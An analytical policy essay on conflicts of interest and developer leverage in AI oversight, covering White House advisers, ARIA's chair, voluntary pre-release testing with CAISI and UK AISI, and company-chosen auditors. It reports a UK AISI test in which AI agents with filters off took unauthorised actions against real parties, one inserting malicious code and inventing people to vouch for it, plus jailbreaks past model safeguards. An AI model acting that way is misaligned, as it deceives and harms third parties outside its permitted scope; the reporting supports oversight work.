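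There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a testing rule that applies to all of them can be worth a great deal to each. An adviser with shares in one could influence the rule without handling a case that names the company.

### The President's science council

On 26 March 2026 Sacks said that his time as a special government employee had ended and that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* puts his departure from the adviser's post in May. He seems to have given up only one of his two posts, since Warren had already addressed him as the council's chair in a letter of March 2025.

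Trump named the council's first 13 members the day before Sacks's announcement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, is the other co-chair. The members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, whose companies build AI models, and Huang and Lisa Su, whose companies make AI chips. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) also lists Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. All but one of the 13 are leading technology executives, and at least nine are billionaires, according to Scientific American.

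The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires councils of this kind to be fairly balanced in the points of view their members represent. The public must generally be able to attend their meetings and read their papers, with exceptions for things like classified material. These rules did not apply to Sacks's individual advice to the president, because the act covers only groups.

Courts have disagreed about whether anyone can enforce the balance rule, because the act doesn't define which points of view count. AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) notes that Trump's order creating the council calls for "diverse perspectives and expertise". The membership looks lopsided on AI oversight, with nobody from a consumer group, a union or a state government. The White House could answer that balance depends on a committee's job, and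 that this council's job is to strengthen American leadership in science and technology.

Compliance with the openness rule is easier to see. In April 2024, President Biden's version of the council livestreamed its discussion of a report on AI in research, according to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024). Two of its three co-chairs came from universities. A viewer of such a meeting can notice when an executive argues for a recommendation that would help their own company, but cannot hear what the same executive tells the president at a private dinner.

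Conflict rules are also looser for members of advisory committees. A general exemption lets them advise on a matter that affects their employer if it does so only as part of a wider class. The government can waive other conflicts if its need for the member outweighs them. Zuckerberg would probably need a waiver to advise on rules that could change Meta's value, because the exemption doesn't cover shares in the employer.

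A different group has the main assignment to report on AI risk. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became head of a White House task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its members are senior officials, and Sacks is among the outside participants, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Officials told the Journal that the task force would leave managing the risks mainly to industry.

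The task force may not have to meet in public, because a federal appeals court held in 2005 that outsiders turn a group of officials into an advisory committee only if they have a vote or a veto. Sacks could therefore help shape a report on AI risk in private. He had told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", but he also said that developers who could not make their products safe should step aside for people who could.

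### Matt Clifford and ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds high-risk science, from neurotechnology to climate research. It does not oversee AI companies, so Clifford's case can't be evidence that a developer influenced an oversight body. The case does show in unusual detail how a government tried to manage a conflict of interest while he stayed in post.

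Clifford was ARIA's founding chair, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). He had also been the prime minister's AI adviser and had written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told MPs that officials had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and agreed terms in August with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. Under those terms, Clifford would stay out of decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop the company from gaining an advantage from what he learned at ARIA.

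The public learned of Clifford's new job on 2 September, almost five weeks after officials did. He had become Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America, and planned to keep the ARIA chair, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026). He would therefore deal on Anthropic's behalf with the British government, which sponsored the agency he chaired.

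Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI that the arrangement created "a clear conflict of interest". In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what assessment preceded the agreement and how the government would protect ARIA's independence and its commercially valuable information. She also asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious to manage by recusal.

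Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day, saying that he didn't want his Anthropic role to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan observes that the same facts fit both accounts.

He did not leave at once. McDonald agreed that he would stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor, so the transition gave him two more months in both jobs. The terms became stricter and more detailed:

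- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during the transition.
- Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly.
- He could not use the chair to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on any use of these measures.

### What recusal could contain

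If the board votes on a grant that Anthropic wants, recusal can deal with the conflict of interest. Clifford leaves the room, the other members decide, and the minutes record his absence.

Recusal works less well when the interest touches much of an agency's work. Much of the research ARIA funds is about AI or uses it, as Onwurah noted. If Clifford had stayed out of everything that might help Anthropic, he would have missed a large part of ARIA's business as its chair. The transition terms partly avoided this by focusing on decisions that would benefit Anthropic disproportionately. He could probably still have discussed a programme to buy more AI computing time for scientists, for example, because it would help Anthropic no more than its rivals.

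A chair also learns what an agency may fund next and which research teams look promising. Even if Clifford never passed this on, he would still know it while advising Anthropic. A department that reads a report every two weeks would be unlikely to notice if this knowledge affected his advice.

Private conversations are also hard to control. A minister who called Clifford about ARIA would be speaking to someone whose other job was to represent Anthropic to governments. The terms forbade him to use either position to benefit the other, but the call could strengthen a relationship useful to Anthropic even if he never mentioned the company.

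The ban on partnerships went beyond recusal and put ARIA itself at a disadvantage. If Anthropic had offered ARIA's researchers free use of a model that autumn, the agency could not have accepted, however good the offer, because of its chair's other job.

There is no public evidence that Clifford steered money or information from ARIA to Anthropic. McDonald told Onwurah that he was confident in the measures and had asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process. He did not identify any kind of conflict that recusal couldn't handle. One such conflict would be an Anthropic executive chairing UK AISI. Recusal would leave the chair with very little to do. The executive would have to stay out of tests on Anthropic's models, and probably its rivals' models too, because a bad report on OpenAI could help Anthropic.

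Clifford had to avoid only one company, but Sacks, an AI adviser, had stakes in 449 companies linked to AI. He could hardly recuse himself from everything that might affect them and still do his job, which helps to explain why the White House gave him a waiver.

### What advisers change

Agenda-setting came up more often than any other mechanism in Wei and colleagues' interviews on AI policy, and advisers are well placed to do it. Sacks helped draft the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gave CAISI some of its tasks, including evaluations of Chinese models. He also pressed for an executive order against state AI laws, which matter for oversight because California and New York impose duties on frontier developers that no federal law does. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen's investment firm had lobbied for the order for months. Trump signed it in December 2025. Sacks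 also had some part in later disputes over testing models.

The order is also evidence that an adviser's influence has limits. The White House had shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it. He apparently succeeded through persistence, with help from companies that wanted the same thing, so it is hard to say how much of the result was due to him.

There is little evidence about appointments. David Friedberg, one of Sacks's co-hosts on *All-In*, has a seat on the council that Sacks co-chairs, but Trump appointed him and nothing public shows that Sacks arranged it. A friend's appointment is a reason to ask who suggested the name and who else was considered.

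The clearest effect is on access. Sacks's co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast interviewed several cabinet secretaries after he joined the White House. When he organised an AI summit in Washington in July 2025, the podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for entry to a private reception and other events, according to a proposal that The New York Times saw. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, prevented the podcast from being the sole host. Sacks's spokeswoman said the reception never took place and the podcast lost money on the summit.

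Selling shares would not have prevented all of this. Sacks and Huang had never met before Sacks took the White House job, and people who know them told The New York Times that they became close within months. Huang needed a sympathetic official and could have looked for one regardless of what Sacks owned. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist and one of Sacks's fiercest critics, told NPR that he objected more to Sacks's judgement than to his conflicts of interest. If Trump had hired someone with the same opinions and no investments, the policies might have been much the same.

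A president who has an hour for a subject depends heavily on whoever prepared the options, especially when few other people in the White House understand it. Defenders of such advisers usually argue that they only give advice, and that Trump signed the orders and could have refused. This is a fair point about who is responsible for the orders, but it is weaker as an account of the advisers' influence.

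Governments also need people who have built the technology. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, and Martinis, another council member, is a Nobel laureate, according to the academy's *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). An official who has never worked on chips would struggle to match what Huang and Su know about them. Expertise is a less convincing reason to seek their advice on whether developers should face compulsory testing, because technical skill doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept. A president can ask Huang how many chips it takes to train a frontier model and get advice on exporting them from someone who doesn't sell them.

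## Testing agreements and the companies' control of access

A government that distrusts one adviser can ask another, but it can get an unreleased Anthropic model only from Anthropic. The American testing centre and UK AISI get unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers, who can refuse, delay or narrow almost every stage of a test. In September 2026 UK AISI lost some of its early access to the newest American models for several weeks, although the White House was probably at least as responsible as the companies.

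### The agreements

The first American testing agreements date from August 2024, when the US institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls them the first of their kind. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that sixteen companies had already made general safety commitments to the Biden administration, but that these agreements went further by letting the institute review models. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

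The Trump administration kept both agreements but renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported. The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 cover research and assessments after release as well as tests before it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. NIST announced the 2024 agreements as work on AI safety and the 2026 ones as national security testing, so the purpose seems to have narrowed while the method stayed much the same.

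Outsiders know these terms mainly from press releases. They can't check what the renegotiation removed, whether a company must give notice before withdrawing, or who has final say over a report.

UK AISI also has voluntary agreements with the main developers, and their terms are no easier to find. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* cites the British government's published memorandum with Anthropic, but that memorandum covers AI opportunities, such as using AI in public services. The institute's partnership with Google DeepMind includes joint safety research as well as testing. This gives the institute's researchers a closer look at how the company works, but it also means that some of them depend on the company for their own projects while their colleagues test its models.

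### What the company hands over, and when

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a timetable to the American arrangements. Agencies use classified tests to decide how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance, so a developer can decline to take part.

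It can also cut the time short, because "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum. A developer that plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October could comply with the order by giving the model to the government on either 1 September or 28 September. Three days might be enough to repeat old tests on a new model, but probably not to investigate an odd result.

Which version of a model a company lets testers use matters as much as when they get it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, UK AISI can switch off some developers' filters against hacking because it is a trusted testing partner. If a company refused to allow this, the institute could still judge how well the filters worked, but it would learn much less about what the model could do once someone got past them.

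Under the order, access is also subject to conditions on confidentiality, security, use and nondisclosure, as IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* sets out. Developers have good reasons to want these conditions, since a leak could help their rivals and criminals. But a condition on use could exclude a test the company dislikes, and a nondisclosure clause could keep test results from the public.

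The order also lets the US government help select the trusted partners who get early access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the arrangement as an exclusive American preview. A British tester needs the company's consent and may therefore also have to wait for the US government.

### The tests and the report

A developer can limit how much testing is done even after handing over a model. In July 2026 UK AISI set AI agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with internet access and with the developers' filters switched off. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it.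 A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

If the institute had done only ten of the 122 runs, picked at random, it would have had about a 41% chance of seeing none of this. Testers therefore need plenty of computing power as well as access to the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised significant computing power for American government testing, and technical staff to work alongside the evaluators.

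Anthropic offered CAISI its engineers' help in testing models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The company would presumably make the first judgement about which models those are. The offer is generous given CAISI's budget, and the engineers could save evaluators days of confusion. But they would also see which tests the centre runs, and could explain away a strange result before anyone had recorded it.

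The public descriptions of the agreements don't make clear whether a developer may comment on a draft report. Security researchers often warn a product's maker before they publish a flaw, so that the maker can fix it. When UK AISI's agents misbehaved on GitHub, the institute told GitHub before it published the incident report. It is investigating further with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The incident report stresses that the filters were off, that nobody can buy the models in that configuration, and that the institute's own test design partly enabled the behaviour. These caveats are accurate and readers need them, but a developer's lawyer would also ask for them. An outsider can't tell whether the institute wrote them unprompted. This matters little as long as they are true, but it would matter more if the institute had removed something in response to a developer's comment.

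The company may also be the one to publish a public body's findings. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that one of UK AISI's results on Mythos 5 appeared in the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic writes the rest of the card, so it decides what surrounds the result. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments that month, so the public was left with the company's summary of a government test, though that summary may well match what the researchers concluded.

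### After a bad result

A developer that has volunteered for a test can generally release the model whatever the testers find. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that UK AISI had found ways past the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have exposed instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model anyway. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models and did not dispute the rest. The minister said the government had advised companies on the risks and would keep supporting the regulators of individual sectors.

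Anthropic decided how much to fix before launch. The release was not necessarily reckless. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such attacks, and it may have fixed some of the faults before launch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company used the two bodies' discoveries to improve its defences.

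On 12 June, three days after the release, the American government used a power separate from the testing agreements to impose export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those working for Anthropic in the United States, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

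The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company had argued that the flaw was minor because several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Whether or not it was right, it now has much more reason to want favourable findings from later tests, because this finding led to its best models being off the market for over two weeks.

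### Who withheld the models in September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for a small group of approved partners. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, UK AISI did not receive the model, and this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit it.

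Anthropic said publicly that only a set of US organisations had Mythos 5.1, and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access. He added that it still tested some of the world's most capable models before release and had recently done so with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

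Other British officials were more worried. A government source feared the institute might stop getting the most advanced models altogether, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Some officials suspected Anthropic had acted at Washington's request but had no confirmation.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

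In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the journalist Ross Kelly (2026) connected the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. Once the models were on sale, UK AISI could use them like any other customer, but it had lost the chance to find faults before the launch, and perhaps access to the versions without filters.

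The evidence suggests government pressure in the case of Mythos 5.1 but doesn't prove it. In June Anthropic had needed the US government's approval to restore access to Mythos 5 for even a first set of American organisations, so sending the next version to a foreign agency without asking would have been a considerable risk. But nobody has shown that the request covered Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI gave UK AISI early access to Astra at about the same time. The US government may have finished reviewing Astra first, or the two companies may have judged the risk differently.

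Either company could formally have turned down the White House's request, since it wasn't an order. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* describes their choice as one between withholding the models and displeasing the White House. Anthropic's choice wasn't very free, because the government it risked displeasing had forced its best models off the market three months earlier.

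Retaliation is another possible motive, and the timing fits. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Anthropic withheld the next version only weeks after UK AISI published its incident report, in which Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the bad behaviour. But the American restrictions explain the decision at least as well, and Anthropic had told the institute that nobody outside the United States had the model, so UK AISI was not singled out.

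The dispute eased in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration had dropped its request. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the change and said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped.

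*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was almost six weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. It may have been longer, because the only model Narayan named, according to The Indian Express, was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model doesn't show that those two had resumed sharing theirs. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

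### How fear of losing access could soften a finding

In Laffont and Tirole's model, an official keeps quiet in return for a personal benefit. Fear of losing access could affect an official who wants nothing except to make AI safer. Suppose UK AISI expects to test 12 more models from one developer over the next three years. It has found a moderate fault, and it believes that publishing the details would raise the chance of losing those tests by ten percentage points. Write B for the public benefit of publishing, Δp for the added risk of losing access, n for the number of future tests and v for the value of each. Publishing does more good than harm only if

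B > Δp × n × v

Here the right-hand side is 0.1 × 12, or 1.2 tests' worth of safety information. An honest director might decide that publishing one moderate fault would do less good than that, and report it privately to the developer instead. The developer could then fix it, so B is only the extra good of telling everyone else. Even if each such decision is sensible, after several years the public record would make the company's models look safer than the institute knows them to be.

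Rules on officials' shareholdings and later jobs can't prevent this influence, because nobody gains personally. The developer doesn't have to threaten anything either, because everyone at UK AISI has known since September that the institute can lose access. Ministers restored that access through diplomacy, which may also give the institute a reason not to embarrass the American government.

Under the same condition, a large B or a small Δp protects a tester. A very serious fault makes B large, so fear should distort moderate findings more than alarming ones. Δp may be small because developers benefit from these tests. They get free work from skilled attackers and can tell customers that a government has examined the product. Refusing a test also brings unwelcome publicity, since newspapers reported the missing Mythos 5.1 test within days.

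UK AISI's record counts against the idea that it has become lenient with AI companies. Its incident report named two of the developers it most depends on and described in detail how one agent had tried to deceive real people. The report was equally open about the institute's own mistakes, including the lack of live monitoring and faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to the agents. According to CNAS (2026), the institute developed a new method in February 2026 for attacking the safeguards of models whose inner workings outsiders can't see. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. OpenAI let the institute test Astra after the critical report, so publishing it did not lead OpenAI to cut off its access.

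Still, a public record contains only what the institute chose to publish. A better check would be to compare its internal results with its reports and see whether it left out more about developers that had recently hesitated to share a model. Comparing models the institute can test without permission with those it can't would be less reliable. For example, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, which releases its models openly, but DeepSeek is also Chinese, so an American agency could have other reasons to treat it more harshly than OpenAI.

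### The EU AI Office's right to demand access

The EU AI Office can evaluate a model without the developer's agreement. It can do so if the documents it demands from the developer leave doubt about whether the developer is complying with the AI Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after its scientific panel raises an alert. The Office may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined.

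In August 2026, its first month with enforcement powers, the Office requested only information, and no demand for access to a model has been reported so far. This is a normal order for an investigation, since investigators may be able to answer their questions from documents with less effort. But nobody yet knows how quickly a developer would comply with a demand for access, or how well the Office's small evaluation unit would cope with a model provided unwillingly. A company could fully comply with such a demand without providing an engineer to help the evaluators.

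Legal powers would give the Office less reason to soften its reports, because a developer could not punish a harsh report by refusing the next test. The Office would still want companies to volunteer things it doesn't know to ask for, so some pressure to stay on good terms would remain.

September's dispute exposed a gap in the Act. The Act covers only general-purpose models that a developer places on the EU market, and it does not require the Office's approval before a launch. Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Office would probably have had no right to demand access to it.

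Britain could pass its own law requiring companies to share models with UK AISI before selling them there. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. Such a law would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a good reason to turn down the White House's request in September. It would have helped much less in June, when Washington issued an order and any company that gave the models to British testers would have broken American law.

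## Standards and audits that companies help to shape

A public body with the legal right to examine a model still has to decide what counts as a fault and how hard to look for one. Few governments employ enough specialists to write such standards alone, so they ask the companies to help. The Trump administration is also leaving much of the checking to auditors that the companies will hire. A developer that weakens one clause of a standard benefits every time someone applies it, which can help the developer far more than one lenient tester would.

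### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't list the tests they should run. A code of practice provides the detail, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The EU AI Office organised the drafting from September 2024 to July 2025. Independent experts wrote successive drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on them.

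Developers also had separate workshops with those experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl objected in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that everyone else had much less opportunity to speak, and in some online meetings could do little more than vote for the questions they wanted answered. They also criticised the Commission's choice of contractors to help run the process, including Wavestone, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI and is a Microsoft partner.

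When the Commission set up the process, it explained the workshops by saying that the code was for the developers and that the other participants would receive minutes. The AI Act partly supports this, since it lets the AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models to help draw up codes and gives civil society and academics a supporting role.

A separate meeting with developers is a sensible way to find out whether a proposed test is technically possible, but a worse way to find out whether it costs too much, because the developers have a reason to exaggerate and nobody in the room has a reason to contradict them. Minutes help only after the meeting is over. The contractors' conflict of interest matters more if they summarised hundreds of comments for the experts than if they only booked rooms, because a summary can leave things out.

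Earlier drafts of the code put large-scale illegal discrimination among the main systemic risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft, of March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for them to consider. The final code names four risks that they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

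Industry groups had pressed for a simpler and less demanding code, so moving discrimination off the main list went in the direction they wanted. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can also discriminate. An expert could have made the change because of that definition, without talking to any company. The public record does not settle whether company pressure caused the change. Showing that it did would require the companies' comments and the workshop minutes from before March 2025, and some sign that, until then, the experts had meant to keep the provision.

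The companies didn't get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators for their most capable models. A developer can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives developers less reason to help the profession grow.

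### Standards committees and the American consortium

The EU's formal technical standards on AI come from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has accepted, regulators presume that it meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

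That figure shows who attended, but not whose views prevailed. National bodies vote on the finished standard, and companies often disagree with one another. For instance, a hospital group buying AI wants the seller to do more testing, while the seller would prefer to do less. Large companies' more important advantage is probably time, because writing a standard takes years of mostly unpaid meetings and they can pay an employee to attend all of them. In these documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an expert can remove a duty by getting "shall" changed to "should" at a single meeting.

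In February 2024 the US institute set up a looser arrangement, a consortium of more than 200 organisations to help develop guidance on testing AI. Its members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with universities and civil society groups. NIST kept control of the final text. Because developers could ignore the guidance, they had less to gain from weakening it than from weakening a European standard, though that could change if a law or government contract referred to it.

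### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 goes further, because it leaves the standards to the companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

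- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord acknowledges that governments may eventually turn its measures into law, in which case the law would be based on rules the companies drafted. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Competitors who set standards together also take a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports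 that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

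A company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will check, so the two could negotiate those standards when the auditor is already working for the company. Management will probably also choose the auditor before the board committee reviews anything.

Each company therefore picks its own auditor and will presumably pay it too. Nothing in the Accord prevents the company from switching auditors the following year. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and neither the Accord nor the December commitments require anyone to publish them, so a developer could comply fully while CAISSI, Congress and the public learn nothing about them. Trump has said that AI firms should police themselves, and officials who agree may treat a completed audit as a reason not to inspect the companies themselves.

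Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and the minimum qualifications she recommends would probably bring it customers. Her description of the gaps is correct, but her interest is a reason to be careful about the remedy. Expensive accreditation could exclude small non-profit evaluators that know more about frontier models than an accounting firm does.

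Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer that cancelled its audit would be breaking the law in Illinois, while under the Accord it would face only embarrassment. But the Accord's auditors should be in place at least a year before the first Illinois audits. A legal duty to have an audit also doesn't by itself make the auditor independent, since publicly traded American companies had such a duty long before Enron collapsed.

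### The first outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in outsiders before the December deadlines, and their arrangements suggest what the Accord's audits could look like. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They are to test models and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

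Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. It admits that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to use its AI tools. A damaging finding about a model could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet.

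OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all specialise in studying AI models. It presents the work as supporting its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

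OpenAI can often approve the members of these teams and choose which employees they speak to, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. In September, Sam Altman had promised access like an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired thought the terms would make it easy for the company to hide things.

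Some of the terms do protect the evaluators. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, but it can disclose a refusal to confirm. The public knows more about these terms than about CAISI's testing agreements.

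OpenAI has also tried to influence what outside assessors look for. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors to follow, including time for it to fix problems before publication. The list is useful because OpenAI knows where its models have misbehaved, but an assessor who follows it closely is unlikely to find a problem that OpenAI hasn't thought of.

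Under AEF-1, a standard of their own, evaluators are expected to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Its guidance is that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five for GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but got only four. It disclosed all this to readers under AEF-1, but following the standard did not get it more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power".

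Refusing the companies' money only partly protects an auditor's independence. METR takes no payment from AI developers, but it acknowledges that free computing power and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close friends at the companies, and it shares a research centre with some of the companies' employees. David Sacks has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR disclosed most of these ties itself, which makes it easier for critics to check whether they affect its reports.

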